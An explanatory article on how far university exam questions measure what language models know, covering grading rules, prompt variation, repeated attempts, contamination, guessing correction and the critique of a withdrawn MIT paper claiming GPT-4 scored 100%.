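# How far university exam questions measure what language models know: grading, course differences and small samples

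## How a university exam becomes a benchmark score

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing to reply to text with text. Researchers often test these models on university exams. They give a model questions from past exams, mark its answers and report a percentage for each course, sometimes with a pass or fail. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used in this way, together with the rules for marking the answers.

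University exams are convenient for benchmarks because lecturers have already written the questions and solutions, and there is often a record of how students did. But lecturers write exams for students who have attended a particular course and sit the exam under particular rules. Researchers make many decisions to get from such an exam to a claim like "the model passes operating systems", and none of those decisions are visible in the final percentage.

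Most of the evidence on such percentages comes from three studies. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on coursework from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024) used computer science exams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used law exams from the University of Zurich. The EPFL study has the widest scope, from exercise sheets to whole degree programmes, so its procedure comes first.

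### One question, from paper to claim

Borges and colleagues discuss a multiple-choice question about JOS, a small teaching operating system. It lists four situations, such as the start-up of an additional processor, and asks in which of them JOS acquires its "big kernel lock", which lets only one processor at a time run the core of the system.

Teaching staff at EPFL volunteered their material, which included exams as well as assignments and practical exercises from earlier years. The researchers extracted each question with its solution and converted everything to one format. They then removed duplicates, questions that lacked a text or a solution, and questions that depended on a diagram, plot or image. Where several questions shared an introduction, they copied it into each one so that every question could be read alone. The cleaning removed about 57% of the collected data. A question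 like the one on JOS stays in because it is all text and can be graded with an answer key.

Next, the researchers give the question to the tested model, the language model whose answers they mark. They use a prompt, a piece of text containing the question, its options and instructions to give the letters of the correct options, of which there may be more than one. The EPFL team wrote eight kinds of prompt. With some, the model has to answer straight away. With others, it reasons step by step first, or criticises and revises an earlier attempt. The model therefore answers each question eight times, and its most frequent choice counts as its answer.

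Marking a multiple-choice question means comparing the model's letters with the key. A question with one correct option earns 1 or 0. Where several options are correct, the score is proportional, so a model that chose one of two correct options would get half a mark. Open answers, which the model writes freely, are harder to mark. They include proofs, derivations, programs and legal analyses, and a grader has to judge each one against the reference answer, a solution written by the teaching staff. At EPFL, GPT-4 did most of this marking as a model grader. It read the question, the reference answer and the response, then chose one of four grades from correct to incorrect, which the researchers converted to 1, 0.66, 0.33 and 0.

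The course score is the average of these marks over the n questions from one course:

course score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

This formula gives every question the same weight, unlike most exams. Dinh and colleagues instead added up points, using the maximum the lecturer had set for each question. The difference can be large. In an invented exam with five one-point definitions and a ten-point proof, a model that gets every definition right and the proof entirely wrong scores 83% (five out of six) if questions count equally, but 33% (five out of fifteen) if points are added up. With a pass mark of 50%, the model would pass under the first method and fail under the second.

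Pass marks differ between institutions, so in the EPFL study Borges and colleagues tried thresholds of 50, 60 and 70%. For SciEx, the lecturers in Karlsruhe mapped points onto the German grade scale, which runs from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 with 4.0 as the passing threshold, and adjusted the mapping to the overall performance of the students who took the exam. Whether a model passes therefore depends on the threshold the researchers chose in the EPFL study, and partly on how a particular group of students performed in SciEx.

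The EPFL researchers then grouped courses by degree programme and reported the share of courses in each programme that the model would pass. The mark for the JOS question goes into a course average, which determines only whether the model passes the course, and the programme figure is the proportion of passes. A course that the model passes by one point therefore counts as much as one that it passes by forty.

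### The designs of the three studies

The courses in the EPFL collection come from nine bachelor's, master's and online programmes and include between a third and two thirds of the on-campus programmes' required courses. The two models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were the free and paid versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023, and newer systems have long since replaced them. To check the model grader, 28 teaching staff from 11 courses also marked answers by hand.

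SciEx is much smaller and closer to a real exam sitting. It contains whole exams from subjects such as databases, algorithms and computer graphics, including the questions with images. The researchers gave each model the questions one at a time. The lecturers then marked the answers as they would mark students' work, without seeing the models' names. Marking this way takes a lot of work, which partly explains why SciEx has 154 questions rather than thousands.

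Zurich professors wrote the 2,841 open questions in LEXam, the law benchmark. Fan and colleagues generated its 4,696 multiple-choice questions from 398 original multiple-choice and 363 true-or-false questions. They split the originals into separate statements and recombined these at random into new questions with a fixed number of answer options. There are about six generated questions for every original one, so many of them share material. Three language models grade each answer to an open question, and the lowest of their three scores counts.

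| | Borges and colleagues (EPFL) | Dinh and colleagues (SciEx) | Fan and colleagues (LEXam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Exams, assignments and exercises from 50 courses | Ten computer science exams, 2022–2024 | 340 law exams from 116 courses, 2016–2023 |
| Questions | 5,579 (3,460 multiple-choice, 2,119 open) | 154, in mixed formats | 7,537 (4,696 multiple-choice, 2,841 open) |
| Languages | English and French | English and German | English and German |
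| Images | Removed | Kept (33 questions) | Text questions |
| Tested models | 2 | 7 | 35 on the open questions |
| Who marks open answers | GPT-4, with a human check on 933 questions | The lecturers | Three language models, lowest score counts |
| Student results for comparison | For 197 questions | For 117 questions | None from the original exams |

### Validity and reliability

In educational testing, reliability is how closely a score would repeat with other questions, graders or runs of the same kind, and validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of the score. A score can be reliable even when an interpretation of it is not valid. For example, a model might get almost the same mark every time on a test of five hundred definitions, and that mark might still be poor evidence that the model can prove a theorem.

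In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, the measurement theorist Michael Kane (1990) argued that people validate an interpretation of test scores, not the test itself. On this view, nobody can say whether SciEx is valid until someone specifies what a SciEx score should show. Kane also thought that his field knew a great deal about how to run validation studies but rather little about which ones to run. He illustrated this with an old joke about a pilot who has lost radio and compass and has no idea where the plane is, but reports a strong tail wind and excellent time. Similarly, a benchmark can report averages to a tenth of a percentage point without establishing what they measure.

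Kane's remedy was to write out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, find its assumptions, and focus on the doubtful ones. He expected unstated assumptions to cause the most trouble. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists four inferences in the later form of his framework: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation, and implications or decision.

### Kane's chain, applied to an exam

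Scoring an answer assumes that the reference answer is right, that the mark scheme (the rules for awarding points) rewards the right things, and that the grader follows it. Even the JOS question could be scored wrongly. When a model reasons at length before it answers, its text may discuss several wrong options, so the EPFL team used GPT-3.5 to identify which letters the tested model had finally chosen. If GPT-3.5 misidentifies them, a correct answer loses its mark.

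Generalisation is the inference from the marks on these questions to the expected performance on all similar questions. Kane gives the example of an algebra test that sorts new students into mathematics courses. People say that John got a 60 on the placement test without adding that he took it on May 6 in auditorium B and that Professor Jones marked it, because they assume that another day, room or marker would have served equally well. A report that a model scored 60% in operating systems likewise leaves out the year of the paper, the wording of the prompt and the identity of the grader. *Validation of educational assessments* places evidence of reliability under this inference, including the sampling of questions, their number and the agreement between raters.

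Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together are sufficient for inferring a model's performance on a population of questions from its average score on a sample. The questions must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one population. And there must be enough of them for the average to come close to its long-run value. Past exams may not meet any of these conditions. The Zurich papers came from a public website, where anyone collecting training text could have found them. Questions in the same exam are often related. Two of the online courses in the EPFL collection contribute only one open question each. Because the conditions are not necessary, failing to meet one does not by itself invalidate the inference, but the report should then give a wider margin of error.

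Extrapolation is the step from performance on exam questions to competence in the subject. Kane's placement test may consist of separate multiple-choice items in one sitting, yet the college reads the score as an ability to use algebra in many settings, although nobody observed such use during the test. For language models, Freiesleben and Zezulka split this step into two questions. The first is whether the score carries over to other benchmarks, which researchers can answer mostly by experiment. The second, whether the benchmark captures the task people have in mind, is mostly a matter of argument.

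The last inference leads from competence to a decision. In Kane's example, students below a cut-off take a remedial algebra course and the others go straight to calculus. This makes sense only if the remedial course works and the students who passed would have gained little from it. No algebra score can establish either point. Similarly, a college that lets a language model tutor its students, or that abolishes take-home assignments, relies on beliefs about the consequences and a view of which ones matter.

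Suppose a model scores 80% on a hundred contract-law questions marked by careful examiners, and 80% again on a fresh hundred. The scoring and the generalisation to new questions are both sound. A law firm infers that the model is competent in contract law and lets it draft advice, which would be reasonable if the model were competent. But the exam questions supplied all the facts and tested settled doctrine, while the firm's clients need someone to find current authorities, which the model does badly. The firm's conclusion is wrong, even though only the extrapolation from exam questions to client work failed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observed that a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions all day, a remark that *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats.

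Problems can also start with scoring, as one audit shows. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services on benchmark scores and examines those scores with Kane's four inferences. The scoring inference failed because six of the nine benchmarks that allowed the check worked differently for models from different release years, as would happen if some models had been exposed to the questions before. Generalisation was not established. Extrapolation passed, since estimated capability rose with release date across 757 models and tracked two outside criteria. One likely reason it could pass after scoring failed is that errors in individual scores partly cancel out over hundreds of models. That doesn't help someone who wants to know how one model did in one course.

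Kane's rule for these cases is that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link (quoted from his later work in Reynolds, 2026, *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*). Reynolds adds that two well-supported inferences can still fail to connect if the conclusion of the first differs slightly from the premise of the second. The EPFL study may contain an example. Its human graders checked the model grader in 11 courses, but the model grader's marks feed into the open-answer scores of about forty. For the unchecked courses, the reader has to assume that the model grader behaves as it did in the checked ones, although graders' disagreements vary from course to course.

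### Two purposes

Which interpretation of a score needs support depends on the study's purpose, and the three studies do not share one. Dinh and colleagues set out to measure how well models solve scientific tasks, and Fan and colleagues to measure legal reasoning. Both groups want to learn whether a model knows a subject. Borges and colleagues study what they call vulnerability, the potential for student use of AI to affect a university's assessments and what students learn. They ask whether a student could pass by handing in the model's answers.

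For this second purpose, Kane's third step leads to the mark a course would give the student rather than to competence, and that changes what counts as a flaw. If a model has seen an exam question during training, its answer is weak evidence of knowledge, but a student who hands it in still gets the points. Conversely, supervision in the exam hall does not affect what a model knows, but it determines whether a student can use the model. Borges and colleagues accept that many exams are closed-book, so their warning applies most directly to take-home assignments and unsupervised online courses.

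Whether a way of combining the eight answers is reasonable also depends on which of the two purposes it serves. Besides the majority vote, the EPFL team report a maximum, which counts a question as solved if at least one of the eight attempts solved it. This is a generous measure of what a model knows, since the model gets eight tries and someone else picks the best. It is more reasonable as a picture of a student who cannot produce the right answer but can recognise it. The majority vote is harder to justify for open answers because it is taken over grades, which a student does not have until after handing in the work. The researchers give a hypothetical case in which two of the eight answers are graded correct, two mostly correct and four mostly incorrect. The majority grade is worth 0.33 and the maximum 1, while a student who handed in one of the eight at random would score 0.58 on average.

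Course rules matter even more. Some EPFL courses deduct points for wrong choices, which the study does not do, and many include laboratory or project work, which it leaves out. The questions also don't follow each course's weighting. Borges and colleagues mention a course whose grade is 10% assignments and 90% exam, but whose questions in the collection might be an even mixture. If a hypothetical model scored 80% on the assignments and 40% on the exam, the even mixture would give it 60%, a pass at the 50% threshold, while the course's own formula would give it 44%, a fail.

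The researchers concede that their study does not exactly simulate grading at EPFL, but reply that other universities grade differently, so the collection remains a suitable testbed. That is a fair defence of the general warning about unsupervised coursework, but a much weaker one of the figure for how many courses a student at EPFL would have passed.

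## Which questions are kept and how they are put to the model

### What disappears between the exam and the question set

Whether discarding 57% of the material collected at EPFL biased the score depends on why the questions were removed. Removing duplicates loses no information. Removing questions that had no written solution could move the score either way. Removing every question that needs a diagram probably raised it, as Borges and colleagues acknowledge.

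SciEx offers a rough check, since Dinh and colleagues kept the 33 questions with images. The two strongest models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4V, beat the student average on questions with and without images, but by a wider margin on those without. On the English questions without images, the models' marks were generally better and more of the models beat the students. Language explains some of this, because in German the models did less well relative to students. Still, cleaning SciEx the way the EPFL team cleaned its material would probably have produced better results for the models from the same exams.

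Dropping questions that rely on figures also affects comparisons between courses. A circuits exam that consists mostly of diagrams might be left with only its definition questions, while a programming exam would lose almost none. The two scores would then cover very different fractions of the original exams.

Keeping the images caused difficulties because some models in SciEx accept only text. Dinh and colleagues gave these models the questions without the pictures. That lowers the score, which is fair when testing whether a model could sit the exam, but less fair when testing what it knows about computer graphics. Where a question asked for a drawing, the researchers told the models to describe it in words. Some descriptions were right, but other answers gave the path of an image file that did not exist. It isn't clear whether asking for descriptions raises or lowers the score, since the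 model doesn't have to draw accurately, but some drawings are hard to put into words.

Both studies also gave the models one question at a time. In a real exam, part (c) may build on the result of part (b), so a model that sees part (c) alone cannot carry a mistake forward or reuse a correct result. Dinh and colleagues think the lack of a time limit raised the models' marks, because a longer answer is more likely to contain something correct. However, only the students had taken the course, and lecturers who marked the human–computer interaction exam found that the models lacked the course context that many theoretical questions assumed.

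The EPFL study left out projects and laboratory work because they have no correct answer that is easy to mark. Borges and colleagues recommend assessing students with larger projects, where they expect AI tools to have less effect. If they are right, leaving projects out made the models look closer to passing than they were.

Ignoring penalties for wrong answers also raises the score. Suppose a course gives one point for a right choice and deducts a third of a point for a wrong one. A model with 60 right and 40 wrong answers would score 60% under the EPFL rules and about 47% under the course's own. An unsure student could leave a question blank, but the prompts always asked the model for an answer. Ignoring the weights of assignments and exams can raise or lower a course score, depending on whether the model does better on assignments or exams.

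Most of these changes probably raised the models' scores at EPFL. But Borges and colleagues point out that using the same scripted prompts for thousands of questions had the opposite effect, because a student with a single problem sheet could argue with the model, correct it and try again.

### How many attempts count

Changing only the wording of the prompt raised GPT-4's average from 55.9%, when it had to answer at once, to 65.1%, when it was asked to reason first. A majority vote over all eight prompts reached 65.8%, 0.7 points higher than the reasoning prompt alone.

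Individual courses varied much more. In one computer science course with 36 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 scored 36.1% when it answered immediately and 80.6% when it saw four worked examples and reasoned step by step. That change in prompting took GPT-4 from failing the course to passing it at every threshold the researchers tried.

Borges and colleagues present the 65.8% as what a student with no knowledge of the subject could get. This is roughly right for multiple-choice questions but a little generous, because subject experts chose the best reasoning for the prompt with four worked examples and corrected it where necessary, and such a student would not have their help. The researchers also looked at reports that master's students had written for a class project, which suggested that students would mostly use the simplest prompts: asking directly, asking the model to answer as an expert,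 or asking for reasoning first. For such students, the range from 55.9% to 65.1% is probably a better guide than the vote.

GPT-4 reached 85.1% on the maximum, which counts a question as correct if at least one of the eight answers is correct. That figure applies to a student who can reliably recognise the right answer among the eight. Some of the correct answers will have been lucky, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 knew the answer to 85% of the questions.

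Luck adds up quickly over repeated attempts. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Someone who guesses at random among four options has p = 0.25, so the formula gives a 90% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. The real effect is smaller for a language model because its attempts are not independent, and it often repeats the same mistake. But the EPFL researchers chose a setting that makes answers more varied, and their course results suggest that guessing played a part.

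Thirty-five courses had multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, beat GPT-4 in four of them by majority vote, and in twelve when one correct answer out of eight was enough. In one online physics course with 107 questions, GPT-4 scored 74.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 58.9% by majority vote, but when one correct answer was enough, GPT-4 scored 86.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 89.7%. This is probably because GPT-3.5's answers were less consistent and so covered more of the options, not because it was better at physics. On open-answer questions, where a lucky guess is rare, GPT-4 still scored higher when one correct answer was enough, in every course with at least ten questions.

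### Questions the model has seen before

Everything so far assumes that the question is new to the model. If the model's training text contained the question or its solution, which is called contamination, the model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Its score on old questions will then overstate how well it would do on new ones.

University exam questions are particularly likely to end up in training data, because lecturers post old papers for practice, students share solutions, and companies may collect both from the web. Lecturers also reuse questions, so a question on a new exam may be a copy of one from three years earlier. Dinh and colleagues mention "template questions" that return year after year, and suggest them as one reason why the strongest models did comparatively badly on questions that lecturers had rated easy. Students had practised these questions, and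 Dinh and colleagues assume the models had not. If the old papers had been online, reusing questions would have helped the models instead.

The lecturers found that the models knew very specific facts about the neural network designs covered in a computer vision course, possibly because the original research papers were in the training data. The models deserve marks for this knowledge, just as a student who had read the papers would. A mark stops being evidence of how a model would answer other questions only if the exam question itself was in the training data.

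The most direct way to test whether a model was trained on the exam questions is to search its training text for them. Outside researchers can rarely do this because companies seldom publish their training data. They can check whether an exam paper was on the public web before the model's training ended, but this only shows that the paper could have been in the training data.

A second test compares the model's scores on exams set before and after its training ended. Suppose it scores 80% on the old exams and 65% on the new ones. It may have remembered the old questions (contamination), or the new exams may be harder. If students averaged 60% on both, contamination is the more likely explanation. If the students' average also fell by 15 points, harder exams would explain most of the drop. The test is weaker when lecturers reuse old questions in new exams.

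Researchers can also alter the questions. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) describes a comparison of the usual versions of tasks with "counterfactual" ones, in which some familiar condition no longer holds. An example would be addition in base nine instead of base ten. For an exam, it could be enough to change the numbers in a calculation or the facts of a legal case. A model that has memorised the solution will tend to give the old answer. But a model may also fail the altered version because it is harder, so the change should keep the question about as difficult for a human. The recombined multiple-choice questions in LEXam are only a weak safeguard of this kind, because they reuse the same statements in new combinations, and a model that remembers whether a statement is true can still use that.

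*The Price of Intelligence* looks across many models for signs that they were exposed to a benchmark, and most benchmarks failed this check. If newer models improve on a benchmark more than their general ability predicts, they may have trained on it. This method needs no access to training data, but it cannot distinguish a leaked test from a skill that companies have started to train deliberately, and it provides little information about a single exam.

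The EPFL study's list of limitations does not mention contamination. This omission is serious only for readers who use the 65.8% as evidence of what GPT-4 knew about engineering.

Keeping the questions secret helps prevent models from training on them. Drori (2023), in slides for a talk on teaching AI, argued that researchers should release datasets meant as benchmarks privately, because models train on online data. Dinh and colleagues put SciEx online for anyone to use, so models released since then may have trained on it. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Iddo Drori, then at Boston University, was soon involved in a case where outsiders found the mistakes because they could read the test questions and the code.

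### The MIT curriculum paper

On 15 June 2023 Drori posted *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023), with fourteen co-authors, several of them MIT professors. The paper described 4,550 questions with solutions from 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 could solve a third of the curriculum, and that GPT-4 with the right prompts solved every question in a test set without images. Within a day the paper had spread on Twitter as the news that GPT-4 had scored 100% at MIT.

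The test set had 288 questions. GPT-4 solved 90% of them when simply asked. The researchers then added three similar questions with their solutions as examples, which raised the rate to 93%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 95%, and having the model criticise and improve its answer raised it to 97%. Finally, they had the model answer as various experts it had named itself, and the rate reached 100%. GPT-4 also marked each answer by comparing it with the official solution.

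Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, three MIT students in electrical engineering and computer science, read the paper the day after it appeared. In *What follows is a critical analysis*, they write that they began to doubt its method after an hour and its data after two. *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes their findings and reprints much of the code.

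At least ten questions were impossible to answer. One required a comparison with "problem 2", which was missing from the dataset. Another required a computer terminal, which the model did not have. Some entries were statements rather than questions. Together these made up about 4% of the test set. The perfect score was therefore a sign that something had gone wrong, because no model could have scored much above 96% under a sound procedure.

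The examples in the prompt were one source of the trouble. For each test question, a program had searched the dataset for the three most similar questions and put them in the prompt with their solutions. This common technique is fair as long as the examples differ enough from the question, but the dataset contained many near-copies, including 14 duplicates within the test set. The students measured the longest stretch of text that a question shared with one of its examples, and found that the two were often almost or exactly identical. In those cases the prompt contained the solution. The effect is similar to contamination, except that the leak was visible in the prompt.

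The repeated attempts also leaked information. After each answer, the program had GPT-4 compare it with the official solution. If the grade was "correct", the program moved on; otherwise it tried the next prompt. The published code allowed three prompts and two rounds of criticism for each of three experts, or up to fifteen graded answers per question. One of the criticism prompts told the model that its earlier answer was incorrect, which was information that came from the official solution. According to 新智元, 16% of the test questions were multiple-choice. With four options and fifteen independent guesses, the formula above gives a 99% chance of at least one correct answer.

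The EPFL maximum also selects the best of several attempts, but Borges and colleagues report it as a maximum, beside a majority vote that, for multiple-choice questions, does not use the solution. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a grader with the solution accepted at least one of GPT-4's answers to a question, but they called this a solve rate, which a reader would take to mean how often GPT-4 gives the right answer.

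Drori had defended multiple attempts in his slides a few months earlier. He argued that models should get at least the learning methods that people have, including examples to learn from and chances to correct their mistakes. That is reasonable for practice, since students improve when they get problem sheets back with corrections. But nobody tells students during the final exam whether each answer is right, and giving a model this help requires someone who already has the solutions.

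The code also had programming errors. In the simplest prompt, it swapped the question and the expert's name, so it asked the model to answer the name.

The students then began to repeat the simplest test and mark the answers by hand, with help from volunteers who had doctoral-level expertise. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were mostly correct or belonged to invalid questions. Chowdhuri and colleagues warned that they had not finished or double-checked the marking, but 58% is far below the 90% reported for a single attempt. If the gap is real, the biggest problem was not the retries, which added at most ten points, but perhaps the marking by GPT-4. The paper also reports that GPT-4 got credit for 89% of the 147 question parts whose solution was an image, which suggests faulty marking because GPT-4 could produce only text at the time.

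On 24 June, three MIT professors among the co-authors, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, published a statement. Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT 4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023) quotes from it. They said that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors, although he had been told of problems that needed correcting first. The statement ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises a *Chronicle of Higher Education* report, Solar-Lezama also said that the MIT instructors had never given permission for the use of their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had.

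Drori withdrew the paper the same day. In his note, he cited only the lack of permission to release the data and a model trained on it, and did not address the leaks or the marking. The students thought the supervising authors should answer for the mistakes, not the undergraduates who had worked on the paper.

In their last sentence, the professors claim more than the critique had shown. Chowdhuri objected to the method and left open whether language models could pass MIT courses. A faulty test that gives a score of 100% is no evidence that the true score is low. The hand-marked answers were some evidence that GPT-4 fell well short of a perfect score, but nobody had tested it under the conditions of an MIT degree, with its laboratories, projects and supervised exams.

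Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. A later MIT committee report lists problem sets and take-home exams among the parts of undergraduate life that AI is disrupting. Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments* summarises the report's finding that AI can credibly do most of the work set for undergraduates. A current model would presumably do far better than GPT-4 on the 288 questions, but it still could not answer the ones that lack necessary information.

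## Scoring multiple-choice answers

The critics of the MIT paper had reason to distrust GPT-4's marking. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid that problem, because a simple program can compare the model's choice with the answer key. But the program first has to find the choice in the model's reply, and the researchers have to decide how much credit to give a partly right choice.

### From the reply to a mark

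The EPFL team used GPT-3.5 to extract the chosen letters from the models' replies. They told it to record "none" if a reply contained no option from the list, and such a reply got no marks. Fan and colleagues instead told the models to end their replies with the letter between hash signs, where a program can easily find it.

The strictest approach is to ask for a bare letter or digit and accept nothing else. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) tested four models this way on Greek entrance exams for selective schools and for universities. A model that knows the answer but writes it in the wrong form gets no mark, which may have lowered the smaller models' scores considerably. When the prompt included five worked examples, KriKri-8B, a small model adapted to Greek, rose from 56.7% to 65.3% on the closed questions of the university exams (multiple-choice and true-or-false),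 while its score on open answers hardly changed. Kyriazi and colleagues think the examples mostly showed the model what form of answer was expected.

Questions with several correct options need a further rule. Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and A and C are correct. The table shows the mark for some choices under four rules a lecturer might use.

| Model's choice | All or nothing | Share of correct options chosen | Same, minus ½ per wrong choice (minimum 0) | Share of the four options judged correctly |
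|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Taken literally, the proportional rule of Borges and colleagues gives full marks to a model that chooses every option. The prompts didn't mention the rule, so GPT-4 had no special reason to exploit it. But a model that tends to choose too many options would still benefit.

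### Correcting for guessing

A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction assumes that the model knows the answer to a share c of the questions and picks at random among the k options on the rest. Its expected accuracy a is then c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives

c = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This is the same as deducting 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. With four options, the deduction is a third of a point, as in the earlier example of a course that penalises wrong answers.

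If every question has the same number of options and every model answers all of them, correcting for guessing doesn't change how the models rank. The correction matters more when comparing courses whose questions have different numbers of options. A raw score of 60% becomes 20% on true-or-false questions and 50% on questions with five options.

Correcting for guessing can also change who passes. At EPFL, GPT-4 scored at least 50% in 31 of the 35 courses with multiple-choice questions. If all of those questions had four options and one correct answer, a corrected score of 50% would require a raw score of 62.5%, which GPT-4 reached in only 22 courses. The real questions were more varied, so this is only a rough estimate. The corrected score is also not necessarily fairer, because a lecturer may have allowed for guessing when setting the pass mark.

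The formula's main weakness is that it assumes a model either knows the answer or has no idea. In one EPFL mathematics course, GPT-3.5 got 19.5% of 118 multiple-choice questions right. With four options per question, the corrected score would be about −7%, but a share of known answers can't be negative. The model probably scored below chance because some wrong options were plausible. Partial knowledge makes the corrected score too high. A model that can rule out two of four options has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly, and the formula counts some of those correct guesses as knowledge.

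### LEXam's experiment with more options

Fan and colleagues directly tested how much the number of options matters. They gave models 385 questions on Swiss law, each with five statements to judge, and offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 options while keeping the text and the order of the statements the same. All seven models did worse each time the list got longer. The best model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro (released in 2025), fell from 68.6% to 35.6%.

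| Options | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro, corrected for guessing | Hypothetical model that judges 81% of statements correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.6% | 58% | 71% |
| 8 | 51.6% | 45% | 56% |
| 16 | 45.2% | 42% | 43% |
| 32 | 35.6% | 34% | 35% |

With a pass mark of 50%, Gemini would pass with 4 or 8 options per question and fail with 16 or 32. Neither blind guessing nor chance explains the drop in score, because the score corrected for guessing still falls by about 25 points and the standard error of each raw score is only about 2.5 points.

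A better explanation is how the options were made. Each option is a combination of statements, such as "i, iii and iv". Five statements that can each be true or false allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the longest list contains every possible answer. For the shorter lists, Fan and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from the other 31.

Suppose a model can correctly judge two of the five statements and can only guess on the other three. On the full list, eight options fit what it knows, so its chance of picking the right one is 12.5%. On a list of four, its knowledge usually rules out most of the wrong options, and it would be right about 70% of the time. Correcting for guessing turns these scores into 10% and 61%, although the model's knowledge of the law is the same in both cases. The prompt's instruction to explain why each incorrect answer was wrong also encouraged elimination.

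The last column of the table shows scores for a hypothetical model that judges each statement correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others. It picks the listed option that agrees best with its judgements, choosing at random if there is a tie. Its scores are close to Gemini's at all four lengths, so partial knowledge of the statements would be enough to produce the fall in Gemini's scores, even if the longer list caused no confusion.

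That may not be true of every model. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 58.6% with four options to 16.0% with 32, whereas a hypothetical model of the same kind with the same four-option score would still get about 22% with 32. DeepSeek-V3 may have had some additional trouble with long lists.

Fan and colleagues attribute the falls to guessing and a reliance on spurious signals, and warn that ordinary multiple-choice tests can give overly optimistic results. This warning is fair if someone reads 68.6% as the share of questions on which Gemini had the law completely right. But ruling out an option because it contains a false statement takes legal knowledge, and students do it too.

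The experiment gives weaker evidence about language. Gemini's score dropped from 75.2% to 49.6% on the English questions and from 64.9% to 27.6% on the German ones, which Fan and colleagues see as a sign that models need better multilingual training. However, the English questions almost certainly all come from one introductory course on Swiss law. The subset has 137 English questions and 137 questions from that course, and Gemini's English scores are identical to its scores in interdisciplinary law, the category that includes the course. German may have been harder for the model, or the introductory course may have been easier.

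### Answering without the question

Sometimes the options alone reveal the correct answer to a model that knows nothing about the subject. To look for such clues, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer without seeing the questions. They then tested it on options that it had not seen in training.

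On MMLU, a widely used benchmark that draws on human exams such as the US medical licensing exam, the model got 39% right, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it got 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. Corrected for guessing, its scores were 19% and 34%. The extra options therefore made blind guessing less useful but gave the model more clues. Another language model wrote the extra options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written wrong options are easier to recognise.

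Clues like these are hard to remove. In TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, choosing the odd one out of four options often gave the right answer. A later version has only one wrong option per question, but the trained model still got 83% right without seeing the questions.

The experiment shows that choosing the correct answer on these benchmarks does not always require understanding the question. Subtracting these figures from a model's exam score would still be a mistake. Qwen3-4B reached 41% on MMLU-Pro after being trained to answer without seeing the question, but only 23% without that training. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that sees the question may work out the answer even when a clue is available.

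University exams may have similar clues if, for example, a lecturer words the correct option more carefully than the others. LEXam removes some of these clues by building the right and wrong options from the same statements. But the wording of a single statement can still suggest that it is false, as "always" and "never" often do.

### The same question with and without options

If the options are removed, a model can't eliminate wrong ones or use clues in them. In what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the tested model gets only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same as the correct option, which is easier than judging an answer without a reference answer.

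They tried this on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two benchmarks with answers in ordinary language. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy dropped by over 20% across the models, and the best one reached 60%. Harder subject matter cannot explain the drop, since the questions were the same in both versions. Several models with openly available weights also fell in the ranking, while several of OpenAI's models rose.

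An experiment on competition mathematics shows how far the two formats disagree about individual questions. Chandak and colleagues used a program that can check mathematical answers reliably, and compared its verdicts on a model's free answers with the results of other ways of testing the same model. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which has the same form as the correction for guessing:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

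On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance, ordinary multiple choice reached only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option for a problem it got wrong when it had to write the answer itself. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a very small model doing the matching.

They also tried showing the options one at a time and giving credit only if the model judged every one correctly. The average was about 50%, compared with 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43, so the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model had solved. The course score alone would not show this disagreement.

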